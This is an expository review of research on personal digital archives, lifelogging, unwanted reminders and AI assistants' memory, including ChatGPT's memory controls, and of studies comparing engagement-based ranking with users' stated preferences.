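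The best evidence that personal archives help people is for retrieving information. Filochat, a system that linked recordings of meetings to the user's handwritten notes, beat both paper notes and dictaphones in laboratory experiments and a field trial at Hewlett-Packard. But later, lecture recordings did not significantly improve students' grades, and few people took up more sophisticated meeting recorders. For recollecting past events, pictures from the wearable SenseCam helped at first, but the benefit shrank within months. Families seldom opened the digital mementos that they might have used for reminiscing. Designers had paid much less attention to helping people reflect.

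Almost every lifelogging system dealt with the past, although people have more trouble remembering what they intend to do than what has already happened. Reminding people of what they intend to do is the use closest to the work of a proactive assistant. It depends heavily on giving the reminder at the right time and place, and a complete record of past activity is of limited help with that.

Low uptake is weaker evidence against Bell than it may appear, because hardly anyone had tried recording everything. The equipment was also expensive and awkward, so people may have rejected it rather than the idea. Still, the five uses show why an assistant shouldn't measure a record's value only by how often the user opens it. A woman may never reminisce over her old emails but still need one to settle a dispute with a builder.

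### Keeping without choosing

Most people keep things far less deliberately than Bell did. In *Rethinking Personal Digital Archiving, Part 1*, Marshall (2008) draws on five earlier studies and observations of people with large digital collections, and describes their usual approach as "benign neglect". This works reasonably well for paper photographs, which can sit in a shoebox for decades until somebody wants them. Digital files are easier to lose, but unless something goes wrong, they also pile up without anyone having to decide what to keep.

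People often copy their whole documents folder to each new computer. This takes a few minutes and carries over unwanted downloads along with the only copy of a novel. They occasionally tidy up, but Marshall observed that they usually delete a few files, rearrange some others and stop. Even people with a professional interest in their archives neglect them. Becker and Nogues (2012), in *Saving-Over, Over-Saving, and the Future Mess of Writers' Digital Archives*, surveyed 110 writers and found that most had badly managed files, scattered over many places and labelled without any system.

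A missing file also doesn't show that its owner rejected it. In an earlier survey by Marshall and her colleagues, about two-thirds of reported losses happened because a service closed, an account lapsed, or a provider had a policy that the user didn't know about.

When asked, people may understate how much they would mind losing their files. A man with 13,000 messages in his inbox told the researchers that losing them all "wouldn't be the end of the world". Marshall suspects that people avoid calling a file valuable because they expect to lose it sooner or later.

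Marshall suggests that people show what they value by the effort they put into it. They may email a file to themselves, rename it, share it or save several versions. One woman had more than a dozen versions of a favourite photo, spread over at least six places, because she had edited it, published it, backed it up and sent it to men she was dating. These signs can mislead, since people also copy files for practical reasons such as getting them to a printer. Emailing yourself a single photo reflects a choice about that photo in a way that moving ten thousand photos to a new disk doesn't. Marshall's list comes from interviews, and researchers still need to test how well each sign predicts what people would miss.

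Any sign of a file's value can go out of date, even if the file itself doesn't change. Marshall points out that an ordinary snapshot may become precious when the person in it dies, and that a once-loved picture becomes disposable if its subject has "instigated a painful divorce".

### Photographs that parents could not find

The idea that people return to what they value should be especially likely to hold for family photographs. In *Easy on that Trigger Dad*, Whittaker, Bergman and Clough (2010) interviewed 18 parents of young children, all professionals who looked after their family's digital pictures. The parents gave an average rating of 4.72 out of 5 to the statement that being able to look at pictures years later was a main reason for taking them.

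The researchers first asked each parent, away from the computer, to name important family events from more than a year earlier that they had photographed. They then asked the parent to find a picture of each event. The parents had no time limit and decided when to give up. They failed in 28 of 71 searches, or 39%. Successful searches took two and a half minutes on average, and failed ones nearly four. In 21 of the failures, the parent still believed that the picture was on the computer or a disc. In the other seven, the parent decided during the search that the picture must have been taken with a film camera.

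Whittaker and colleagues infer that the parents had not opened most of their pictures since copying them from the camera. The parents' version of Windows showed each new folder as a list of file names until someone switched it to thumbnails, then remembered the change. All the parents preferred thumbnails, yet folder after folder opened as a list. However, the parents said they had last looked at a picture more than a year old only 39 days before, on average. They may have kept going back to the same few pictures.

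These parents seemed to care about the unopened pictures, though an assistant with only the access log might conclude otherwise. In the searches, they tried again and again and became visibly upset when they failed. One said she was "full of despair" about her archive. The interviewer had set the task, which may have added to their embarrassment, and few parents would tell a researcher that they don't care about photos of their children. But many of the photos were also meant for the future. One mother wanted her children to leave home with "a big box of memories", and a parent with that plan has little reason to open the pictures this year.

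The study also allows a rough estimate of how little keeping a picture reveals. Parents estimated that they deleted 17% of their pictures, so they kept 83%. Suppose that 10% of all the pictures matter a great deal to a parent and that she keeps every one of those. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a picture matters, given that she kept it, is

$$P(\text{matters}\mid\text{kept})=\frac{1\times 0.10}{0.83}\approx 0.12$$

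Keeping the picture has raised the chance only from 10% to 12%. Eleven of the parents also picked out favourites, about 9% of pictures on average, to print, email or put in a special folder. If the favourites include half of the pictures that matter, the chance that a favourite matters is

$$P(\text{matters}\mid\text{favourite})=\frac{0.5\times 0.10}{0.09}\approx 0.56$$

The 10% and the half are invented, but the contrast depends mainly on people keeping most things and singling out only a few. With these figures, a picture that the parent did not single out still has about a 5% chance of mattering, so an assistant couldn't safely delete all such pictures.

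The parents blamed their many failed searches on the number of pictures and their own disorganisation. Three of them used subfolders systematically and found a larger share of their pictures than the others did. That doesn't show that subfolders would help everyone else, because parents who file carefully may also remember events better or take fewer pictures. A study that observes people's existing habits cannot separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to assign similar parents to different ways of filing and test them a year or more later.

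*It's too much for us to handle* (2023) describes a repeat of the study with smartphone users. Collections had grown, and the average failure rate for pictures stored in computer folders was 71%, compared with 43% in the original study when calculated in the same way. For pictures in phone apps, which offered a timeline, search and face recognition, it was 29%. These trends offset each other, so the overall failure rate did not differ significantly from a decade earlier. The tools might not explain the whole gap between folders and apps, because people may leave different kinds of pictures on their phones than they move to a computer. But if the tools explain much of it, a record of which old photos someone opens partly reflects how good her search tools are. *Exploring Memory Cues to Aid Information Retrieval from Personal LifeLog Archives* similarly warns that an archive is of little use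 if its owner cannot find the useful parts.

### What people pointed to at home

Another disadvantage of digital mementos is that people forget they own them. *Socio-technical Lifelogging* (Whittaker, Kalnikaite and colleagues, 2012) summarises a study in which 16 parents gave researchers a tour of their homes and pointed out objects that brought back important memories. Only one of the 159 mementos they chose was digital, a set of maps that a keen cyclist had made. All of the parents had large digital collections, but when asked directly about digital mementos, they at first denied having any apart from photos. After more specific questions, they remembered saved emails, videos, collages and recordings of radio programmes.

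A person's first answer to "what matters to you?" can therefore leave out things that a better question would bring to mind. An assistant that knew about the emails could ask about them specifically. That is a more modest use of a log than deciding from it what the person values.

How often the parents handled an object did not predict whether they would choose it as a memento. About 28% of the mementos were everyday things such as cups, clocks and a coffee machine, and the researchers thought that daily use kept the memories alive. But the parents had to fetch another quarter from out-of-sight places such as the back of a drawer or wardrobe. A sensor counting touches would have ranked some mementos near the top and others near the bottom.

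### How old are the things people reopen?

*Stuff I've Seen* (Dumais, Cutrell and colleagues, 2003) describes a tool for searching everything a person has already seen on their computer, including emails, web pages and documents. Logs of its use by 234 Microsoft employees over six weeks recorded more than 8,200 searches and nearly 2,500 opened items, three-quarters of them emails.

People opened recent items most often, but they also returned to much older ones. Of the items they opened, 22% were less than a week old, 46% were less than a month old, and about 10% were more than a year old. The oldest went back eight years. An assistant that hid everything older than a month would have hidden more than half of the items these people opened.

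For items up to a month old, Dumais and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of openings $f$ falls with the item's age in days, $d$:

$$f(d)\propto d^{-0.68}$$

On this curve, people open ten-day-old items about a fifth as often as one-day-old items, and thirty-day-old items about a tenth as often. The decline slows with age, so demand for old items never quite disappears. The fit is loose, and the figures cover only what people opened through the search tool. People can often find this morning's email without searching for it, so the log probably overstates old items' share of daily use.

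The log also didn't record how much each item mattered. Someone might open a meeting agenda every week and her employment contract once in five years, on the day she is dismissed. An assistant that ranked her files by how often she opened them would put the contract below the agenda.

One part of the study did have comparison groups. Dumais and colleagues randomly assigned users to a version that sorted results by date or one that sorted them by estimated relevance, and everyone could change the order. Among users who started with dates, 71% of searches used that order and 12% used relevance. Among those who started with relevance, 50% of searches used dates and 39% used relevance. The starting order clearly influenced people, as defaults did in the savings plans, but many of those given relevance switched to dates. Their switching is better evidence of a preference for dates than the 71%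 is, though the lead for dates in that group was not statistically reliable.

Dates seem to have helped because people remembered roughly when they had seen something. They also remembered who was involved, and a quarter of searches included someone's name.

### Predicting memorable events

If people search their past by date, a few well-chosen events could help them. In *Learning Predictive Models of Memory Landmarks*, Horvitz, Dumais and Koch (2004) tried to predict which calendar entries people would regard as landmarks. Five colleagues went through several years of their own calendars, which held between 1,743 and 3,864 entries each, and marked the entries that would help them search for files on a timeline. For each person, the researchers trained a statistical model on 80% of the entries and tested it on the rest.

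The models used about 30 properties of each calendar entry, such as its length, location and guests. They also used measures of how unusual the place and the people were for the calendar's owner. Long events, events in unusual or special places, and time marked as busy or out of the office were more likely to be landmarks. Regular meetings rarely were.

The models' predictions matched their owners' labels on 78% to 95% of the test entries. These figures are less impressive than they sound because most entries are not landmarks. Participants typically marked two to four a week. On a calendar with 15 entries a week and three landmarks, a model that labeled every entry as a non-landmark would be right 80% of the time. The trade-off between false positives and missed landmarks is more informative. When the researchers set one participant's model so that 90% of the events it displayed were true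 landmarks, it missed half of the landmarks. Horvitz and colleagues consider this tolerable for a timeline, where one or two good landmarks a week are enough to navigate by, but a model that misses so many would be a poor basis for deciding which records to delete.

*Models of Memorability* (Horvitz, Dumais and Koch, 2016), a companion paper, reports results for six people and tests whether a model trained on one person works for another. Many of the scores were high, which the researchers took as an encouraging sign that one general model might serve everyone, though they wanted a much larger test. Oddly, one column of results contains 0.88 five times and 0.12 once, and the two numbers add to 1. Some of the models may have given every event the same label, which would make them look accurate wherever landmarks are rare.

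The same paper cites an experiment that compared timelines with and without landmarks. Landmarks cut the time people needed to identify a search result from 24 seconds to 18, which is good evidence that they help. But the experiment's landmarks came from simple rules, so it doesn't show that the statistical models would do any better.

A memorable event may also be unimportant or unwelcome. In one of the prototype's example screens, the only event that passed the strictest threshold was "Mary's surgery". It may be an excellent guide to files from that month, but the user might not want to see it on an ordinary morning. A weekly dinner with her father might matter more to the user than any conference abroad, but it would make a poor landmark because it happens so often. Participants had marked what would help them find files, and the models learned to predict that.

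### Recording less, and choosing better

Whittaker, Kalnikaite and their co-authors drew four principles for lifelogging systems from observations of parents and experiments on memory. The first, selection, is to concentrate on important events instead of saving everything, because parents got lost among thousands of pictures. Jacquemard and colleagues report that some ethicists also worry that trivial records will crowd out important ones. The second, embodiment, is to connect digital records with physical objects, since almost all the mementos people pointed to at home were physical.

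The third principle, synergy, is to support people's memory where it is weak rather than replace it. Earlier work by Whittaker and Vaiva Kalnikaite had found that people ignore even a complete and accurate recording of a conversation when they think they can remember it. An unopened recording may therefore mean that its owner remembers the conversation well. The fourth principle, reminiscence, is to help people enjoy and reflect on the past as well as look up facts about it.

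Whittaker and colleagues built four systems to test the principles. They report support for selection and embodiment, but conclude that synergy and reminiscence need more work, both in theory and in engineering. Selection still requires someone to decide which events are important, and that is the hard part for an assistant. Bell's answer was to keep everything and let software filter out the dull items later. This avoids discarding a picture before anyone knows it will matter, but the software would need better evidence of the picture's value than whether someone kept it or how often they opened it.

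## Studies of remembering, forgetting and unwanted reminders

Keeping every record is worthwhile only if people benefit from seeing old records again. Researchers have tested whether they do, using cameras, recordings and phone apps, and have interviewed people who wanted to get rid of their records. Whether an old record helps someone depends partly on what they want from the past and whether they went looking for it.

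### What a wearable camera brings back

*Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?* (Sellen, Fogg and colleagues, 2007) tested the SenseCam on 19 undergraduates. The students wore the camera for two days, and the researchers compared the students' memory of those days with their memory of two ordinary days on either side. The camera automatically took an average of 643 pictures a day, and the students took between 27 and 140 more by pressing a button.

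About three or ten days later, the students had two minutes to write down everything that had happened in one half of a day. They marked an event "remember" if they could relive it, and "know" if they had only worked out that it must have happened, like a music lesson they had every Tuesday. They then put ten pictures in order and had another two minutes to add events. The pictures were their own for a camera day and another student's for an ordinary day, which controlled for the effect of a second try. Ten of the students took another test after four months.

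Students recalled more events with their own pictures than with another student's. The number of extra events they could relive appeared to fall over the four months, whichever pictures they saw, though the decline narrowly missed statistical significance. Sellen and Whittaker's later statement that the benefit shrinks within months is therefore plausible but not firmly established. What students could work out, rather than relive, declined over time only with another student's pictures. With their own, they could work out about as much after four months as after three days.

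The long-term result is uncertain for three reasons. By the last session the students had already seen the test pictures once, which may have kept the events familiar. Nobody could check that the events they listed had happened. Wearing the camera was also memorable because other people commented on it. Students therefore recalled more about camera days even before seeing any pictures, and after four months they could relive almost nothing unaided from the days without the camera. Sellen and colleagues recommend that a future study have people wear the camera on the comparison days too.

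If the difference between remembering and knowing is real, it limits what an assistant can learn by asking about the past. A woman who sees a picture of a restaurant from last spring can probably say that she was there with a colleague. But if the assistant asks whether she enjoyed the visit, she may infer her answer from the picture, which the assistant also has, in which case her answer adds little evidence. The assistant would have learned more by asking her on the evening of the visit.

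The students also relived more events after seeing pictures the camera took automatically than after seeing pictures they took themselves. Sellen and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people photograph events they would remember anyway, so those pictures add little. Marshall could still be right that effort reveals value, because the students may have photographed what mattered to them even if the automatic pictures were better reminders. So someone choosing pictures to jog a friend's memory might pick different ones from someone saving pictures from a failing disk.

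### Consulting a record or trusting memory

In Kalnikaite and Whittaker's laboratory experiment, whether people consulted a recording depended on both the device and their confidence in their own memory. They preferred a quick answer that might be wrong to an accurate one that took effort to find.

Someone who doesn't check a record may therefore just find it too slow to use, even if she isn't sure of her memory. An assistant that searches the record and answers in a sentence removes most of the effort, so people will probably consult their records more often. They may also accept the assistant's answer when it is wrong and their own memory was right.

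### Records people want to lose

People also leave records alone because they find them painful. For *Design for forgetting*, Sas and Whittaker (2013) interviewed 24 people about their digital possessions after a romantic breakup and found that the possessions were often upsetting. UC Santa Cruz notes in its account of the study that digital photos and emails are quick to delete, but social media has made forgetting more work.

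The participants were aged 19 to 34, with a median age of 23, according to Pacific Standard's *The Digital Land Mines of Modern Break-Ups*. They dealt with their possessions in three main ways, with varying success in getting past the breakup, and only one group deleted everything. Deletion is crude, because an item is either there or gone. People who wanted to be selective had collections so disorganised that they couldn't easily find everything connected with the relationship, and they later came across painful items unexpectedly.

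Sas and Whittaker say they found strong evidence for the value of intentional forgetting. Their interviews are good evidence that people want to forget, but weaker evidence that disposing of things helps them forget. People who were already recovering may have found it easier to delete things, and interviews after the event can't separate cause from effect.

One of the study's suggestions for designers is software that automatically collects everything connected with a former partner. An assistant with access to a user's mail, photos and messages could do this well. But to help the user forget the relationship, it would have to compile a thorough inventory of it, and the user would need to trust that the inventory had been deleted afterwards.

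Someone who can't bear to see a picture this month may want it in ten years. In interviews for *Digital possessions after a romantic break up* (Herron, 2016), people described some possessions as tainted, but emotional reminiscing was also a theme. The study lists both disconnecting and reconnecting as things designers could support.

### Year in Review and Echo

In December 2014, Facebook was encouraging people to share a "Year in Review", an album it put together partly from likes and comments (KSL, *Facebook's 'Year in Review' brings up tragic events*). The web consultant Eric Meyer had avoided making one because his six-year-old daughter, Rebecca, had died in June. In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, Meyer (2014) describes finding her picture in his feed anyway, on a sample album with a party background and the words "here's what your year looked like!" Facebook kept showing him the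 advertisement with new backgrounds. He could hide it from a drop-down menu, but he thought many people wouldn't know that. Facebook later apologised.

Ranking pictures by popularity can put a sad one with many likes above a happier one, as PBS points out. Meyer grants that a program can't easily determine whether people liked a picture because it was hilarious, astounding or heartbreaking.

One of his readers proposed a filter that would skip any picture if a tenth of its comments contained words such as "sorry" or "condolences". That might have spared Meyer, but it would have missed other cases that readers described under his post. One reader's album included a picture of the reader and his wife with a man they had met on holiday, and she had since left the reader for that man. The comments were presumably cheerful when the picture went up. Another reader, whose father had died, found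 the album painful but shared it to be honest about the year. A third had lost a parent in February and complained that the album started in spring, as if Facebook were erasing the loss. No filter for sad pictures could have suited all of these readers, though people who comment on such a post aren't a representative sample.

Meyer proposed two simpler fixes. Facebook shouldn't fill in a picture until it knows the person wants to see pictures from that year, and it should ask whether she would like a preview. If she says no, it should ask whether to offer one later or never again.

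Looking back can also do people good. In 2013, Ellen Isaacs, Whittaker and colleagues found that recording everyday experiences in a phone app called Echo and reflecting on them later improved people's wellbeing.

Their finding is compatible with Meyer's experience because the two situations have little in common except that an old record reappears. Echo's users had chosen what to record and were using an app made for looking back. Meyer had decided not to look back, and Facebook selected the picture based on other people's reactions and presented it as a celebration. The effect of a reminder also depends on mood. Low mood tends to bring sad memories to mind, though some people deliberately recall good times to cheer themselves up, so the same picture might help someone one evening and upset her the next.

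An average improvement can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that 1,000 people see an old picture, that 980 of them gain 1 unit of wellbeing and that the other 20 lose 30 units each. The average is still a gain:

$$\frac{980\times 1-20\times 30}{1000}=0.38$$

With these invented numbers, a study that reported only the average would find that the pictures help. If the app asked first and the 20 declined, nearly all of the benefit would remain. The app would have to ask without showing the picture, because showing it would cause the harm that asking is meant to prevent.

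### The case for expiry dates

Asking permission controls what an assistant shows people but leaves the records in place. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of internet law, thinks keeping the records is the real problem. In his 2009 book *Delete*, he argues that for most of history people forgot by default because recording anything took effort, and that cheap storage has reversed this. Records now outlast the circumstances that made sense of them, and others can use them to hold people to what they once said or did. He proposes that people set an expiry date when they save something, after which the computer deletes it.

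Gordon Bell would answer that nobody knows in advance what they will need. To set an expiry date, the owner has to predict this when they know least about the record's future.

Expiry dates also require decisions that most people avoid. In practice, people would accept whatever date the software suggested, so the software company would choose what they forget. And an expiry date on one file doesn't delete copies of it elsewhere.

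These objections are strongest for photographs and letters, which nobody can replace, and much weaker for a log of clicks or an assistant's guess that someone is interested in running. If that guess expires too soon, the assistant can make it again the next time that person looks up a race. The argument for expiry is therefore better for what an assistant has inferred than for what a person has made or received.

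### Four ways to let go of an old interest

Suppose a woman trained for a marathon, searched for shoes and training plans every week, and then hurt her knee and gave up running. Two years later, her assistant still has the entry "is a keen runner" and the searches it was based on.

It could delete both. The shoe suggestions would stop at once, and nobody could find the searches in its memory later. But the assistant could no longer help if a physiotherapist asked how far she used to run each week. If she took up running again, it would have to start from nothing.

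The assistant could instead demote the entry, keeping it but moving it out of the way. Ofer Bergman, Whittaker and colleagues designed GrayArea to do this with files. People drag the files they seldom need into a grey region at the bottom of a folder, where they can still find them. For the former runner, the assistant would stop bringing up running but could answer if she asked about it. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own supportive chatbots, suggested a similar way to block certain memories of painful conversations for a time and reactivate them later. Others in the study wanted to remove conversations, and one wanted to keep everything. Demotion suits people who are undecided, but it doesn't protect the entry from someone else who gets into the account.

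A third possibility is to let the inference decay, so that the assistant becomes less confident of it as time passes without new evidence. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* includes a decay factor of this kind. If the assistant's confidence starts at 0.9 and halves every six months, then after $t$ months it is

$$c(t)=0.9\times 2^{-t/6}$$

Confidence that she is a keen runner would fall to 0.45 after six months and about 0.06 after two years, without anyone having to tell the assistant anything. But the assistant would keep suggesting shoes for a while after the injury, when she would least want to see them. The rule also treats a gap in activity as loss of interest, which is wrong for seasonal activities. For someone who skis every January, confidence would fall to 0.25 by December, just as she starts planning. No single rate works for both people, because a half-life of three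 years would keep confidence at 0.73 for the skier but also at 0.71 for the injured runner a year after she stopped.

Or the assistant could replace the entry with "used to run, but stopped after a knee injury". This is the most accurate of the four and keeps the history that the physiotherapist wants, but the assistant would have to find out what happened. If the woman never mentions her knee, the log shows only that the searches stopped. "Has lost interest in running" would fit that equally well, and the assistant could replace an outdated entry with a false one.

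Decay seems best for weak guesses from behaviour, and replacement for facts that change at a known time, such as an address. Demotion fits things that are painful but still true. Deletion removes the most, so it makes sense when the person asks for it, and the assistant should then delete both the evidence and the conclusion it drew from it.

### Deleting the chat and keeping the conclusion

Systems often store a conclusion about a user separately from the evidence for it. When a ChatGPT user mentions her marathon plan, the system may save a short sentence such as "User is training for a marathon" for use in later conversations. Deleting the original conversation does not delete that sentence, as OpenAI told users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), when it began testing the feature. If the sentence is wrong, deleting the conversation may even make matters worse, because the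 user can no longer check where the sentence came from.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 of these memories, all from before the 2026 redesign, in chat histories donated by 80 users. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. About half contained psychological information, most often the user's preferences, wishes or goals. OpenAI had said that it steers ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asks, but 35% of the participants had health information in memory. The figures for sensitive information are approximate, because GPT-4o did most of the labelling and its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators 74% of the time.

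Dash and colleagues overstate how many of the memories are directly grounded in what users said when they put the figure at 84%. That figure measures overlapping words, and the text they searched included earlier memories as well as the users' own messages. When they searched only the message that triggered the memory, the overlap was 47%. In a separate check, GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased somewhere in the user's history, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support.

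In one weakly supported case, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana" after a user asked for "bands like Nirvana". That is probably true, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. Dash and colleagues also think that earlier memories may shape later ones, so a user who deletes a mistaken memory could still have others based on it.

### The 2026 redesign of ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI replaced this system in June 2026. Its *Dreaming* explains that the older saved memories tended to go stale and that ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation. The new system, called dreaming after the background process it relies on, works across many conversations and keeps revising an overall picture of the user. It replaces outdated memories, so in OpenAI's example "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

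Users can read a summary of the result, which covers subjects such as their work, hobbies and travel. They can correct it and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* notes that individual entries also have a "Don't mention this again" option. That option would have suited Meyer, although he would have had to see the entry first.

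The summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't list individually, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. A "Sources" panel under some answers shows which chats, files or emails contributed to them, but it may also leave some out. A user can therefore review much of what ChatGPT has inferred about her, but can't confirm that she has seen all of it.

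Removing something is also complicated, because each control reaches only part of the system:

| What the user does | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The conversation | Any saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | The memory, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | Mentions of the same fact in past chats |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Some future references to the topic | The chat, file or email it came from |
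| Turns memory off | Personalisation from memory | Past chats, which ChatGPT may draw on again if she turns memory back on |
| Disconnects an app such as Gmail | Future access to the app | Past chats that used its contents |

To remove her marathon completely, the former runner would have to delete the saved memory, the entry in the summary, every chat that mentions it and any training plan among her files, and disconnect the mailbox that holds her race confirmation. If she misses one of these, ChatGPT may infer the interest again. "Don't mention this again" is much easier, but it is a form of demotion, and a user who mistakes it for deletion will wrongly believe that OpenAI no longer holds the information.

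ChatGPT's redesigned memory did better in OpenAI's own tests, which Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* summarises. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. Accuracy on questions where the passage of time changes the right answer rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, so the system still got about one in four of these wrong.

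These tests measure whether ChatGPT uses a memory correctly when a prompt calls for it, not whether the user was glad that it came up. OpenAI's examples of preferences include being vegetarian and "don't bring up Stan again." Suggesting a meat recipe to a vegetarian is a nuisance, but mentioning Stan could be much more upsetting, and an average score for following preferences doesn't show how often the more upsetting mistakes happen.

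### How users experience an assistant's memory

Many users don't accurately understand how an assistant's memory works. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, found that a substantial group believed it lasts only for one conversation. Others thought it was part of the model's training data, and many said they didn't understand it. Some of those who believed that memory ends with the conversation opened a new chat to make the assistant forget a faulty instruction. In ChatGPT, a new chat no longer guarantees a clean start, because it can draw on earlier conversations. To get a clean start, a user has to open a temporary chat and choose the unpersonalised option before typing anything.

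People who use AI as a companion often welcome being remembered. The participants in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), another interview study, associated it with immersion and a sense of shared experience. But they distinguished between a companion that uses a remembered detail and one that announces it has remembered. They also wanted the memory to suit the situation and their mood. One participant described a companion that kept returning to specific details of a painful experience despite the participant's attempts to move on. The study doesn't estimate how common such episodes are.

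*Before Bringing It Up* proposes treating attempts to close, redirect or restart a conversation as evidence of how far the user expects the assistant's memory to extend. Like other implicit feedback, these attempts are ambiguous. Someone who opens a new chat may be trying to escape a painful subject, or may have a question about her camera and expect the assistant to know which model she owns. The assistant could use the camera model as usual and leave the painful subject alone until she raises it. If it has misread her, she loses little, because she can still bring the subject up herself.

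## Tests of engagement against considered judgement

Most measurements of the gap between what people do and what they endorse come from social media. Platforms choose posts by predicting what each person will click on, watch or reply to. Researchers can therefore collect the posts a platform chose for someone and ask whether she wanted them.

### Rating the tweets that Twitter picked

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested Twitter's algorithm against the judgement of 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers queried Twitter's data service for the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and rated each tweet, including whether they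 wanted to see tweets like it.

On average, users preferred the algorithm's tweets to the most recent ones, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm's ten would be rated higher than one from the recent ten about 52% of the time. Users rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets, so under the same assumption, the algorithm's tweet would be rated higher only about 45% of the time. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier.

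The algorithm had a far larger effect on how much people used Twitter. From 2016 Twitter kept some users on a chronological timeline as a comparison group, and a 2022 analysis found that this group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review of what platforms have learned, cites that figure. Judged by activity logs alone, people strongly preferred the algorithm's version, but their ratings show hardly any preference. The usage and ratings figures come from different users in different years, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

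A rating that someone gives just after reading a tweet is a stated preference and may involve little reflection. Participants answered the same questions about roughly twenty tweets and may have grown tired. They were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the chronological timeline, because people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them.

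Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's timeline, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the algorithm for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include.

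### Actual and ideal preferences

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for what people want and another for what they would like to want. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, then used the answers to train models to predict both kinds of preference.

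In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the articles and received a recommendation from the other ten. It was the article that the models predicted they would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or a random one. The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. Apart from the first row, the results are averages on seven-point scales:

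| Outcome | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants chose between the recommended article and one picked at random from a set of ten. Of the people whom the service offered their "ideal" article, 60% chose the random one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. This let the researchers compare reactions across whole groups, but people don't normally browse that way.

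The study's main weakness is that it measured whether people were "better off" only by their own answers on the same questionnaire. Someone who thinks she ought to read about personal finance may say that she ideally wants the article and, minutes later, that it did her good. Khambatta and colleagues did not check whether anyone went on to save money.

The experiment also doesn't establish that ideal preferences should always take priority. People enjoyed the other articles more, and someone reading on the train home may only want enjoyment. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that each approach has its strengths.

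### Use that people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that gave people a way to act on their own judgement about screen time, then measured what they did. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits until the end of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

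In a separate random assignment, some participants earned \$2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes less a day during those weeks, 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less a day in the three weeks after that. Past use evidently affects later use, which the researchers call habit formation.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a mathematical model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. A self-control problem here means using an app more than you would have chosen to in advance. The limits removed 22 minutes a day. Most of the difference from the 48-minute estimate comes from habit, since giving in today makes the app harder to resist tomorrow. Brookings' *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, rounds the estimate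 to a third.

The 22 minutes is an experimental result, but the 31% also depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. Participants had responded to advertisements for the study and took part early in the coronavirus pandemic. Surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues expect people who simply find a limit feature on their phones to cut back less.

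A person might also set a limit out of guilt and be no better off for it. Participants with limits reported less mindless use and a closer match between their actual and ideal screen time. This is some evidence that the limits helped, though the standard is still the participants' own ideals. Participants who received payments scored higher on an index of wellbeing. They improved in concentration and avoiding distraction, but there was no statistically significant change in their happiness or life satisfaction.

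### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

Platforms have huge numbers of clicks and relatively few explicit judgements. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a way to use one rare judgement to interpret many kinds of behaviour. They applied it to the notifications that Twitter sends about tweets a user might like. These notifications have a "See less often" button, which they call the anchor, and the method assumes that a user never presses it on a notification she values.

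Let $V=1$ mean that the user values a notification and $V=0$ that she doesn't, let $A=1$ mean that she presses the button, and let $B$ be some other behaviour, such as replying. Since every press comes from a notification that the user doesn't value,

$$P(A=1\mid B)=P(V=0\mid B)\times P(A=1\mid V=0,B)$$

and therefore

$$P(V=1\mid B)=1-\frac{P(A=1\mid B)}{P(A=1\mid V=0,B)}$$

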